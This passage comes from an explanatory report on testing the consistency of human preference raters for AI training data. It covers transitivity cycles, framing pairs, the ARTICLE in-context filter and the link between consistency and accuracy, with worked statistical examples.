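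Both figures describe combined judgments, because Hui and Berberich took a majority vote on each pair before checking transitivity, partly because single workers had judged too few complete triples. Voting removes much of the noise. If three raters like the noisy one above voted on every pair, the share of cycles would fall from 11% to about 4%, so the majority could be transitive 96% of the time even if each worker's rate were clearly lower. The pages also came in equal numbers from three grades of relevance, which probably made many of the pairs easy to judge.

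Hui and Berberich cite a study by Carterette and colleagues in which six trained judges' individual preferences were transitive on 99% of triples, with no judge below 98%. People can evidently be very consistent when the question is narrow and they know the task. Raters will probably be less consistent when choosing the better of two chatbot answers, because that question is broader.

Ties lowered transitivity mainly in triples with more than one tie. The rate was 98% with no ties, 90% with one and 32% with two or more. Amidei suggests that chance might explain why strict choices looked transitive and choices with ties did not, since random answers are transitive 75% of the time without a tie option and 48% of the time with one (13 of the 27 possible patterns). But a large difference remains after correcting for chance with the kappa formula, which gives 0.84 for strict choices and 0.52 with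 ties.

A more likely explanation is that small differences add up. A rater may see no difference in detail between A and B, or between B and C, but still see that A is more detailed than C. These judgments are intransitive even if the rater was careful. Developers who offer a tie button should therefore count only cycles in which the rater picked a winner in every comparison.

### Why most preference datasets cannot support the test

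The test requires the same rater to judge each pair among three answers to a prompt separately. If different raters judge the pairs, a cycle does not show that any of them has intransitive preferences, because three raters with transitive preferences can disagree in a way that makes the majority's choices cyclic. This is Condorcet's paradox, known from voting theory since 1785.

A large preference dataset doesn't necessarily show whether individual raters' preferences are transitive. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million preference labels for answers to 300,000 questions. Most of the labels come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, and record that a later comment received a higher score than an earlier one. The scores pool many people's votes, and labels derived from them cannot form a cycle, because if A outscored B and B outscored C, then A outscored C. Jahan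 and colleagues tested transitivity only for AI judges.

Other projects ask raters to rank several answers at once. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise labels and 84 triples, and none of the triples can be a cycle. The absence of cycles is therefore no evidence of consistency, since a rater who would have given cyclic judgments on separate pairs must still put the answers in some order, and the resulting labels look just like those of a rater with a firm order in mind. Rankings do produce many labels quickly, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, cites a proof that identifying the different types of rater in a mixed group requires rankings of three or more answers rather than separate pairs.

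Software that skips redundant questions has the same effect. Amidei describes a tool that would not ask a rater to compare A and C if the rater had already preferred A to B and B to C. This saves a lot of work, but Amidei would first check on a sample that raters are consistent.

To run the test, developers would need to generate at least three answers to some prompts and have the same rater compare every pair of answers to each of those prompts. The pairs would be spread through the rater's queue, with each answer's side of the screen chosen at random. A rater who always picks the left-hand answer would produce cycles as often as one who chooses at random, while a rater who always picks the longer answer would produce none.

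### When cycles can be reasonable

Counting cycles as errors assumes that a rater ought to have a single ranking. Kenneth May (1954) disputed this in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*. He asked 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, presented in pairs. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Each beats one of the others on two of the three criteria, so anyone who picks the partner with more advantages will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Seventeen students (27%) did this. Random choices would produce cycles about 25% of the time, but equally often in each direction. None of the 62 students had the opposite cycle, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

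May concluded that utility theory, which represents preferences by giving each option a score, cannot describe many real preferences even approximately. Reward models usually give each answer one score, so they have the same limitation.

Cycles can arise even when each choice looks reasonable. Suppose a rater chooses one answer over another if it is noticeably better on one criterion and not noticeably worse on any other. Answer A might be noticeably more accurate than B, B noticeably clearer than C, and C noticeably more complete than A, with all the other differences too small to notice. The rater then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Asudeh, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Crowdsourcing Pareto-Optimal Object Finding by Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that this kind of preference need not be transitive even if the judgments on each criterion are.

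Tversky studied a related rule. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so they treat applicants within three IQ points of each other as equal and hire the more experienced one. If three applicants have IQs of 110, 112 and 114, and the lower-scoring ones have more experience, the employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third. But they also prefer the third to the first, because those two are four points apart. A rater who picks the more accurate answer unless the difference is slight, and then picks the better-written one, would follow the same rule.

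To test whether people choose this way, Tversky designed five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5 to $4. He showed the chances only as sectors of a disc, which made small differences hard to see. He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who seemed prone to cycles. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction. They tended to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were adjacent and the better odds when the gambles were far apart.

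A second experiment, on choosing college applicants, also found more cycles than noisy but transitive choices would produce (31% of triples, compared with an expected 20%). None of the participants had noticed their own cycles, and some flatly denied them. One participant first attributed them to a mistake, but after hearing the rule explained, called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

The standard objection to cyclic preferences is that they can be exploited. Someone who has A, and who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, should be willing to pay a little for each exchange, and would end up with A again but less money. Tversky accepted this but doubted that the behaviour was necessarily irrational. Comparing options one feature at a time saves effort and usually gives good results, and he had designed his experiments to target the cases where it fails.

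### How much of the evidence is noise

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that most reported cycles are consistent with preferences that are transitive at every moment but vary over time. Their example is a professor who always meets a student at the nearer of two places. On Mondays she teaches beside the alumni centre, on Wednesdays beside the library and on Fridays beside the coffee shop. Each day she has a clear ranking by distance, but over the term she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity although she never had a cyclic preference.

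If someone always chooses from some transitive ranking, but not always the same one, their choice probabilities must satisfy the triangle inequality for every triple:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The professor just passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone with rates of 90%, 90% and 70% fails because the total is 1.1, even though these rates satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. For up to five options with forced choices, any probabilities that satisfy these inequalities could have come from a mixture of rankings.

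When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight students, only one violated the inequalities by more than chance could explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles and 20 choices per pair. One student violated the inequalities significantly, in two of the three sets. The test was reasonably sensitive, detecting about 77% of violations in simulations.

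This evidence considerably weakens Tversky's case but doesn't settle it. A person who switches between opposite cycles can also satisfy the inequalities, and Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data. Birnbaum's *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011) disputes their assumption that people draw a new ranking at random for every choice. Later experiments have had mixed results. Butler and Pogrebna's *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2018) used lotteries designed so that cycles could be the most common pattern. Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* reports that many individuals in six replications of Tversky's task violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. Wang, He and He's *Transitive mate preferences* tested a question similar to May's, using repeated choices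 between romantic partners, and found that transitive models fitted better overall. Systematic cycles seem to be real but uncommon outside material designed to produce them.

The triangle inequality is little help in finding careless raters. A coin-flipper passes, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. Counting cycles catches coin-flippers, but it can't identify people whose preferences are truly cyclic. In the 18-student replication, the student who violated the inequalities in two data sets produced 29 and 46 cycles out of 200 triples in those sets, while the counts in data sets with no significant violation ranged from 0 to 55. Cycle counts mostly measure how much a person's choices vary, which repeat-agreement measures more directly.

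### Cycles in recent preference data

Several recent papers on training language models treat cyclic human preferences as an established fact. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* states that people's preferences contain cycles when different attributes dominate different comparisons. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) says cyclic patterns are "often present" in human feedback and cites Tversky, but tests its method on artificial cycles. Tversky's evidence came from screened students choosing between gambles designed to produce cycles, so it only weakly supports "often". No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted cycles in the choices of individual people comparing AI answers.

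Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, had language models judge four answers to each prompt by comparing all six pairs, and found at least one cycle in 5% to 9% of the sets. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in 62.5% of them. The researchers attribute the cycles to random error and note that a steady bias, such as always preferring longer answers, would cause none. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) instead explains cycles in a model's choices as the result of mixing several coherent rankings, much like the professor's.

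Developers would treat cycles differently depending on whether human raters produce them through slips or by switching between criteria. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes correcting labels, or giving them less weight, when they create cycles that contradict a reward model trained with human-verified data. That makes sense for slips, but it could erase real information if raters are switching criteria. Amidei accepts that transitivity is a less suitable measure when the criterion is as general as overall quality, because a rater may attend to grammar in one comparison and fluency in the next without being unstable. Many preference labels come from similarly general questions. Asking about a single criterion would make cycles easier to interpret, but it would measure the rater's consistency only on that criterion, and they might be less consistent when judging answers as a whole.

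## Measuring whether related judgments fit together

A rater can repeat every choice and never produce a cycle, yet judge a request harmless in one wording and dangerous in another. Researchers test for this kind of incoherence by comparing a rater's judgments on different items that ought to be related. For probabilities, the rules of probability determine how the judgments should be related. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) gives the example that the chance of rain must equal the chance of warm rain plus the chance of cold rain. Values have no equivalent rules, so someone has to decide that two requests are equally harmful, or that one answer is worse than another, and a rater who disagrees will look incoherent.

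### Two wordings of one request

People often react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate, although the two are the same. A developer could test for this kind of effect with a framing pair, which shows a rater the same two answers twice but rewords either the user's request or the instruction to the rater the second time. Framing consistency is the share of these pairs on which the rater judges both versions alike. For scores from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues count a difference of up to 15 points as alike. They treat a difference of more than 30 points as a sign of a constructed preference, one the rater formed on the spot from whatever stood out in the question.

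Some mismatches are just ordinary wavering. Suppose a rater prefers answer A with probability p under one wording and q under the other. The two choices match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If developers also repeat each wording unchanged, they can isolate the effect of the rewording:

average repeat-agreement − framing consistency = (p − q)²

When p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, repeat-agreement averages 0.67 and framing consistency is 0.58, and the 0.09 difference comes from the wording. If rewording only moves the rater from 0.8 to 0.7, the difference is 0.01, far too small to measure in one person. Unless wording has a large effect, then, framing pairs mostly measure the same thing as exact repeats, which is how much a rater's answers vary when the wording stays the same. PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings on which Ghafouri and colleagues tried the method, has no exact repeats, so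 this variation may explain some of the large differences they found.

Someone also has to check that the two versions mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues rule out pairing "accurate" with "accurate and complete" because the second adds a criterion. They accept pairing "harmful" with "dangerous", although a demeaning joke can be harmful without being dangerous. A rater who scores such a joke 60 for harm and 10 for danger has understood both words.

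In PluriHarms, software picked out seven pairs of similar prompts, and one researcher judged three of the pairs equivalent. In one equivalent pair, about a nuclear reactor, the first prompt asked how to override the boron controls and raise reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms. The second asked for a plan to maximise power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Raters gave the first an average score of 79.6 and the second 64.7, but the averages within each of the other two equivalent pairs differed by no more than 1.1 points.

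Ghafouri and colleagues attribute large score differences on the reactor pair to wording. But the first prompt sounds more like sabotage and the second more like reckless engineering, so a rater could have a reason to score them differently. Comparing each rater's gap with the group's 15-point gap instead of with zero might be fairer, but the score would then depend partly on agreement with other raters, which it is meant to exclude.

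Developers can give two wordings of an item to different raters without collecting extra labels, but this only shows which items are sensitive to wording. To score individual raters, developers have to show the same person both wordings, preferably some days apart.

### Pairs in which one item is worse

For the other four PluriHarms pairs, the researcher set an expected order. A request counted as worse if it targeted younger children, asked for more graphic cruelty, lacked a stated safety purpose or sought broader personal information. A rater violated this order by scoring the supposedly milder request more than 15 points higher. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret violations as likely non-attitudes because they think no coherent set of values would reverse the order.

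This is too strong for some of the pairs. In one, both prompts ask which household objects people use to injure themselves, and the second adds that the writer wants to avoid the risks. The researcher expected the second prompt to get the lower score, but a rater who has worked with people in crisis might see the reassurance as a warning sign and score it higher. Another pair contrasts a question about what makes children under 12 trust someone online with one about which topics or "personas" win the trust of 14- to 16-year-olds. The first question has the more vulnerable target, but the second hints more strongly at deception. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a single researcher set the expected orders and that unusual values could explain a violation.

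A rater who gives every prompt a score of 50 has perfect framing consistency but fails to tell bad requests from worse ones. Ordered pairs can catch this rater, but only if developers count equal scores as failures, which Ghafouri and colleagues did not do. That rule would also penalise a rater who gives two appalling requests 100 each because the scale goes no higher.

A forced choice between two answers avoids this ceiling. A developer could insert a factual error into a copy of an answer and ask raters which version is better. Hardly anyone would dispute the expected order, so the pair would be an ordinary attention check with an answer key. It would identify raters who aren't reading but reveal little about how coherently a rater handles contested material. When a pair leaves more room for judgment, the score depends more on whether the rater shares the researcher's judgment.

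### Several items on one value

A cross-item check looks for a steady position across many items that involve the same value, such as privacy. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, and kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each theme in which a rater had scored at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

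Each random set contains as many scores as the theme does. A ratio well below 1 means the rater scores prompts on this theme more alike than prompts in general, and a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference. The baseline comes from the rater's own scores, so raters don't look inconsistent just because they use the whole scale.

However, the ratio counts all variation within a theme as inconsistency. Suppose a rater's scores have an overall variance of 900, and the rater gives five privacy prompts, in rising order of seriousness, scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. These five scores have a variance of 1,000, so the ratio is about 1.1, no better than random. A second rater with the same overall variance who gives all five prompts a 60 gets a ratio of 0, the best possible. The first rater gets a worse ratio for showing more discrimination, which is the tendency to give different judgments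 to things that differ.

The ratio works as intended only if the prompts in a theme deserve similar scores. Language models group the prompts into themes, and the researchers assume that prompts in the same theme are about equally harmful. A rater who objects to exposing private citizens but not politicians is following a principle, but the theme "privacy" is too coarse to capture it.

### ARTICLE: predicting a rater's labels from their other labels

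A researcher can test whether some of a rater's labels predict the rest, without choosing related items by hand. Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025) built a filter on this idea in *ARTICLE* (Annotator Reliability Through In-Context Learning). In-context learning means that a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, without retraining.

The filter works on one rater at a time. Dutta and colleagues split the rater's labels at random, putting ten into the prompt as examples and holding back the rest. They then asked Mistral-7B-instruct, a small open model, to guess how the rater had labelled the held-back comments, and scored the guesses with F1:

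F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

A hit is a comment that both the rater and the model label offensive. The researchers removed all labels from any rater whose F1 fell below a threshold. They then combined the remaining labels separately for Democrats, Republicans and Independents. They drew examples from 70% of each group's data and tested how well the same model predicted the group's labels on the other 30%.

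They tried the method on two datasets of offensive speech. They sampled 20,000 comments from Toxicity Ratings, which covers Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The same five people labelled each set of 20 comments. VOICED has 2,338 YouTube comments on US cable news, labelled by 726 people. Raters in both datasets used a five-point scale, which the researchers reduced to two labels by treating the lowest two points as inoffensive.

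Dutta and colleagues compared thresholds of 0.35, 0.45, 0.5 and 0.6 with no filtering. The F1 for group labels generally rose with the threshold, then levelled off or fell slightly above 0.5, though the pattern was more erratic for Independents. A threshold of 0.45 beat no filtering in almost every case. They seem to have chosen it after seeing these results, so the gains may be somewhat inflated.

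They also compared ARTICLE with CrowdTruth, a consensus method that scores raters by their agreement with others. The table gives the F1 for each group's labels after filtering.

| Group | Toxicity Ratings, CrowdTruth | Toxicity Ratings, ARTICLE | VOICED, CrowdTruth | VOICED, ARTICLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.669 | 0.696 | 0.449 | 0.616 |
| Republicans | 0.642 | 0.671 | 0.435 | 0.605 |
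| Independents | 0.665 | 0.696 | 0.453 | 0.557 |

ARTICLE leads CrowdTruth by about 0.03 in Toxicity Ratings and by 0.10 to 0.17 in VOICED. Only the Toxicity Ratings comparison is well matched, because the researchers set CrowdTruth's threshold there at 0.6 to keep about the same share of raters as ARTICLE. In VOICED they set it at 0.7, which probably removed far fewer raters than ARTICLE did, since elsewhere in the paper it takes a threshold of 0.86 to remove about half of the VOICED raters.

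### Which raters ARTICLE removed

At the 0.45 threshold, ARTICLE kept about 70% of raters in Toxicity Ratings and about 55% in VOICED. More than 80% of the comments in each dataset still had labels. Losing about 45% of the raters in VOICED is a lot for a filter meant to catch unreliable work. Dutta and colleagues report that Democrats generally had the highest retention rate.

The paper's counts of flagged raters allow a rough calculation for VOICED, at thresholds where each method removed about half of the raters:

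| Share of VOICED raters kept | ARTICLE | CrowdTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 55% | 45% |
| Republicans | 46% | 53% |
| Independents | 50% | 62% |

ARTICLE kept Democrats at the highest rate, while CrowdTruth kept them at the lowest. The nine-point gap between Democrats and Republicans under ARTICLE is barely larger than chance would explain. In Toxicity Ratings, both methods flagged a larger share of Republicans than of Democrats. The share was about 23% higher under ARTICLE and about 45% higher under CrowdTruth. Filtering by self-consistency still left a political slant, but in both datasets the widest gap between groups was smaller under ARTICLE than under CrowdTruth.

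In VOICED, the overlap between the raters flagged by ARTICLE and those flagged by CrowdTruth was smaller than chance would produce, although Dutta and colleagues describe the overlap between the two methods as substantial. ARTICLE flagged 362 of the 726 raters and CrowdTruth flagged 341. If the methods were unrelated, about 170 raters would have been flagged by both, but only 104 were. Raters who disagreed with the crowd were therefore more likely than others to pass ARTICLE's test. This fits the aim of protecting dissent, but it also means that ARTICLE disproportionately removed raters who agreed with the crowd. In Toxicity Ratings, the overlap was somewhat larger than chance would produce.

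The F1 score may explain part of this. Dutta and colleagues don't specify whether their F1 covers only the offensive label, as is usual with two labels, or averages both. If it covers only the offensive label, it depends heavily on how often a rater uses that label. Suppose the model gets three of ten test comments wrong for each of two raters. The first rater found two comments offensive, and the model identified one of them and wrongly flagged two others, for an F1 of 0.40. The second found eight offensive, and the model identified six of them and wrongly flagged one other, for an F1 of 0.80. Only the second rater passes, although the model was equally accurate for both. Raters who seldom take offence would tend to fail this test while agreeing with the majority about mostly mild comments.

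A rater who labels at random can also pass the filter. If the rater flips a coin and the model labels half of the comments offensive, the rater has about a 55% chance of reaching 0.45 on ten test comments. Roughly ten were available per rater in Toxicity Ratings, where raters labelled comments in sets of 20 and ten of those labels went into the prompt. Dutta and colleagues warn that the method is less reliable for people who have given few labels.

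### Whether ARTICLE improves the data

Dutta and colleagues conclude that ARTICLE identifies reliable raters, "hence improving data quality", because the remaining labels became easier to predict. But they used Mistral-7B both to remove the raters whose labels it predicted badly and to predict the remaining labels, so some improvement was to be expected whether or not the removed raters had been careless.

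Dutta and colleagues also recalculated each group's test labels after removing raters, so each method was scored against different answers. If half of the raters found all swearing offensive, the other half objected only to slurs, and the model leaned towards the first view, removing the second half would raise F1 even if all of those raters had been careful. It would be more convincing to have both flagged and unflagged raters label the same comments again two weeks later and check whether the flagged raters repeat their earlier labels less often. Researchers could also train a classifier on the filtered labels and test it on new labels from an unfiltered group of raters.

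Dutta and colleagues offer agreement between language models as evidence that the method is stable. They used each of two or three models to flag the lower-scoring half of raters, then compared the lists. The number of raters on both lists divided by the number on at least one was between 0.60 and 0.68, so 75% to 81% of the raters flagged by one model were also flagged by the other, compared with 50% by chance. This makes it unlikely that the scores are mostly noise, but it can't rule out a shared bias, because models trained on similar text may predict the same people poorly.

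In one of the paper's examples of inconsistency, a rater labelled as offensive a comment that left abortion "between the woman and God" and dismissed the protests as ridiculous. The same rater did not object to a comment that defended abortion rights and insulted the religious right. Dutta and colleagues see a contradiction because both comments oppose government control, but the question was whether the comments were offensive. A rater who dislikes religious moralising and has no sympathy for the religious right could give these labels.

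The other three examples look worse. Each rater marked a friendly remark as offensive and a crude or racist one as inoffensive. These raters may have been careless, or they may have read the scale backwards. A rater who read it backwards would still be self-consistent, and developers could correct their labels by reversing them.

A small language model is poorly suited to detecting this. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave language models examples with correct labels and examples with reversed ones. On a hate-speech dataset, after eight correct examples, 84.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's predictions matched those it made without examples. After eight reversed examples, it followed the reversed pattern only 46.3% of the time, slightly less often than chance. Krishna Kumar draws the same general conclusion for all eight small models in the study, including a version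 of Mistral-7B. Few real raters hold views as extreme as a full reversal, but the closer a small model's predictions stay to those it makes without examples, the more ARTICLE measures how far a rater agrees with the model.

The method should work better with larger models. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that large models could follow reversed examples when small ones could not. ARTICLE used Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and GPT-3.5, which are all far weaker than current models, so its results probably understate how well the method could work for unusual raters today.

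*Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (2025) found that raters with minority views can match a language model better than other raters do, which can amplify their views. Developers therefore can't predict from a group's size how the filter will affect it.

The model's own labels also change with the prompt. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, reports substantial variation between equivalent prompts when a labelling task requires interpretation, and less when it depends on factual knowledge. Taking a majority vote across several prompts made the labels more reproducible. ARTICLE used a single prompt, so averaging over several would be an easy way to reduce noise in the rater's score, though it would not remove any bias common to all the prompts.

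The risk is greater if a language model rewrites labels as well as scoring them. In *Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model checks subjective labels on topics such as emotion and morality, and the method replaces labels that differ from the model's output with that output. This keeps examples with mistaken labels that filtering would have removed, but it also replaces a person's opinion with the model's when the original label was an unusual but sincere judgment.

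### Raters who use a different meaning

Even a perfect coherence test, like repeated questions, would miss a rater who consistently takes "helpful" or "harmful" to mean something other than what the developers intended. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental traits, call this a failure of measurement invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people.

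Suppose a user whose dog has died asks whether they could have noticed the illness sooner. Answer A lists the early symptoms, and answer B offers comfort. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative chooses A, and one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive chooses B. Neither rater will choose differently if the request is repeated or reworded. Each rater's choices on similar prompts will also form consistent rankings and be easy to predict. These checks only compare judgments that a rater made with the same meaning in mind, so they can't detect that the two raters interpret "helpful" differently. If the two kinds of rater are equally common, a standard reward model will score A and B equally, although neither kind of rater thinks they are equally good.

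Two raters can also interpret "harmful" differently while each is coherent. One may judge how upsetting a text is to read, while another judges what could happen if someone acted on it. The first will give a high score to a cruel short story and a low one to dry instructions for sabotage, and the second will do the opposite.

An ordered pair might detect one of them, because the expected order depends on what the researcher means by the word. But it would count the difference as an error, indistinguishable from carelessness. ARTICLE could also count it as an error if its language model failed to learn the unfamiliar meaning from ten examples. If the model did learn it, the rater would pass and the difference would stay hidden.

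Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other tools for finding such differences. Differential item functioning analysis matches people from different groups who give similar scores overall, then looks for items that one group still scores higher. If the groups differ only on graphic fiction, for example, they may be using "harmful" differently. The analysis needs many raters per item and groups chosen in advance, so it can flag a badly worded question but can't provide a weight for an individual. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest a more direct method, interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria and reach their judgments.

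How developers should handle a disagreement between raters depends on its cause. If raters understand "helpful" differently, developers can ask narrower questions instead, such as whether an answer is accurate or clearly written. If raters agree on the word's meaning but want different things, clearer instructions won't help, and developers may need to model their preferences separately. The two cases are often hard to tell apart, since a rater may take "helpful" to mean comforting because they think comfort matters more than information.

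## Testing whether consistent raters are accurate

Consistency weighting assumes that raters whose judgments are consistent also tend to give better labels. Researchers can test this only where they have another way to tell good labels from bad ones. The evidence therefore comes mostly from quiz questions, probability puzzles and forecasts, with some from golf.

### How consistency limits accuracy

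A rater who is very inconsistent can't be very accurate. In measurement theory, the reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences rather than random error, and researchers can estimate it by correlating two rounds of the same test. Random error has nothing to do with whatever the score is supposed to predict, so it spreads the scores out and weakens the correlation:

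observed correlation = correlation without random error × √reliability

Since a correlation can't exceed 1, a score can't correlate with anything at more than the square root of its own reliability.

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, used the formula in reverse. They combined several tests of judgment into one score, which correlated at 0.46 with being a superforecaster, one of the top 2% of participants in a forecasting tournament. They then divided this by the square root of the score's reliability to get 0.73, their estimate of the correlation for an error-free score. The two figures imply a reliability of about 0.40, which would cap the score's correlation with any other measure at 0.63. The corrected figure is useful for theory, but 0.46 is the figure that applies when selecting people with the actual score.

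For choices between two answers, the cap takes a simpler form. Suppose a rater makes their usual choice with probability p on every pair, and the usual choice is correct on a share c of the pairs. Then

accuracy = cp + (1 − c)(1 − p) = 0.5 + (2c − 1)(p − 0.5)

If the usual choice is always correct, accuracy is p. If it is always wrong, accuracy is 1 − p.

| Repeat-agreement | Chance of the usual choice (p) | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
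|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.58 | 0.7 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.68 | 0.8 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.82 | 0.9 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 0% | 100% |

Greater consistency widens the range of possible accuracy in both directions. A consistency score near 0.50 means the labels are close to noise, while a score of 1.00 is compatible with any accuracy. Becoming steadier makes a rater more accurate only if their usual choices are right more than half the time. For steady raters to be more accurate than wavering ones, their usual choices must be right about as often as other raters', and no check of internal consistency can establish this.

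### The rater who always picks the longer answer

A rater who always picks the longer of two answers will match themselves on every repeat, even when the answers swap sides. They will also never produce a cycle, because length puts any set of answers in order. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, this rater is right 60% of the time. A rater who picks the better answer 75% of the time is more accurate, but matches themselves on only 62.5% of repeats (0.75² + 0.25²). Weights based on repeat-agreement would therefore favour the less accurate rater.

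The length rater's mistakes also do more harm in training because they all push the reward model the same way, while a careful rater's mistakes are scattered and largely cancel out over many labels. Suppose three careful raters and one length rater judge pairs in which the shorter answer is better. On average, 56% of their labels favour the better answer (3 × 0.75 out of 4). If the developers double the length rater's weight, the share falls to 45% (2.25 out of 5), and the reward model learns to prefer the worse answer. Where the longer answer is better, doubling the weight only raises the share from 81% to 85%.

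Few raters can be this crude, but length does influence real ones. OpenAI's summarisation team found that controlling for length lowered raters' preference for its models' summaries over human-written ones by about 5%. This figure is an average across raters, so a few who rely heavily on length would not show up in it. Some preference for length is also legitimate, since a longer summary can cover more of the post.

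### Rewarding discrimination as well as consistency

A rater can also be consistent without distinguishing between the options. *Expertise-based ranking of experts* (Herowati, Ciptomulyono and colleagues, 2017) gives the extreme case of an expert who compares four options and calls every pair equal. These judgments are perfectly consistent, so a ranking based on consistency alone would put this expert first.

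The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure that avoids this. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index divides discrimination by inconsistency. For n items that a person scores r times each:

discrimination = r × the sum over items of (item's mean − overall mean)² / (n − 1)

inconsistency = the sum over all scores of (score − item's mean)² / (n(r − 1))

The index is high if a person gives different scores to different items and similar scores to the same item when rating it again. It is the F-ratio from an analysis of variance.

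Herowati and colleagues work through an example from a study in which doctors estimated the chance that patients had heart failure. Five of the 45 patients came up twice without the doctors' knowledge. One doctor's pairs of estimates, in per cent, were 96 and 96, 18 and 12, 94 and 91, 95 and 98, and 25 and 27. Discrimination is 3,365 and inconsistency is 5.8, and dividing the first by the second gives an index of 580. A doctor whose estimates were all close to 50 would score about 1, and one who answered exactly 50 every time would have no index, because discrimination and inconsistency would both be zero. The doctor in the example was unusually consistent. Mellers and colleagues report that, across all 27 doctors in the study, the two estimates for a patient differed by more than ten points in 38% of cases.

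Five repeats are too few to rank doctors who are about equally consistent. If a doctor's errors follow a normal distribution, chance alone can make the measured inconsistency anywhere from a sixth to two and a half times its true value.

Herowati and colleagues also adapted the index to pairwise comparisons, so that it doesn't need repeated judgments. Their experts rate how strongly they prefer one option to another from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference. If an expert rates A over B at 0.7 and B over C at 0.6, A over C should be 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.8, and any difference between this and the expert's actual rating counts as inconsistency. The same calculation could work for preference labels that record strength. It assumes that strengths add up, but the sum can fall outside the scale. For example, strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 would imply 1.2, so the method has to rescale its estimates.

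Neither version of the index detects a rater who scores answers by word count. Such a rater would distinguish sharply between answers and repeat every score exactly, so their index would be infinite. Herowati and colleagues acknowledge that a person can get a high index by being consistently wrong.

Researchers have also compared the index with accuracy on tasks that have known answers. In one experiment, 20 students added and multiplied numbers in their heads. In another, 12 experienced golfers putted at a target from different distances. People with a higher index tended to make smaller errors, with a rank correlation of 0.46 for the students and 0.68 for the golfers. These results are encouraging but imprecise, since a correlation of 0.68 among 12 people has a 95% range from about 0.2 to 0.9. Among the golfers, closeness to the group's average shot was a better guide to accuracy, with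 a correlation of 0.89. Measuring agreement with others in this way works well when most people are competent and everyone is aiming at the same target, but raters with different tastes are not.

### Are coherent people more accurate?

A larger body of research has tested whether people whose probability judgments are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, are also more accurate. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) describes early studies by George Wright and co-workers, from 1987 to 1994, that found no consistent correlation between coherence and accuracy. Wright's group concluded that differences in coherence might not predict accuracy at all.

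Collins and colleagues reply that the studies were too small to detect a correlation reliably, which is plausible because detecting a true correlation of 0.2 takes just under 200 people by the usual statistical standards. They also object that the accuracy score squared each error, so errors in opposite directions added up, while the coherence score averaged the errors, so opposite ones cancelled out. Someone whose probabilities summed to 1.2 on one question and 0.8 on another would have looked perfectly coherent. These objections explain why the studies might have missed a real link, but they aren't evidence that there was one.

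Mellers and colleagues looked for a link between consistency and accuracy among people whose accuracy was known. They compared superforecasters with ordinary forecasters and students in two surveys of about 340 people each. Participants read statements, such as that China was "likely" to seize a shoal in the South China Sea by the end of 2014, and gave the best, lowest and highest numbers that the wording could mean. The researchers counted a narrow range as consistency, and a wide gap between "almost certain" and "almost impossible" as discrimination. Their tests of coherence included puzzles about updating probabilities. In one, participants had to work out the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer. Forty percent of superforecasters solved it, compared with 18% of ordinary forecasters and 11% of students.

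Superforecasters did best or tied for best on all of these standards. This fits the idea that good judgment is partly a general skill, but it is weak evidence for weighting raters by consistency. A narrow range shows how precisely someone reads a phrase, and nobody in the surveys answered the same question twice. Superforecasters had also worked in teams, and earlier research found that they were more intelligent than the average forecaster, so ability or practice could explain both their accuracy and their coherence. The three qualities were also only weakly correlated within individuals, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.39, so a developer who picked raters by one quality would get a rather different group than by picking them by another.

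### Weighting forecasts by coherence

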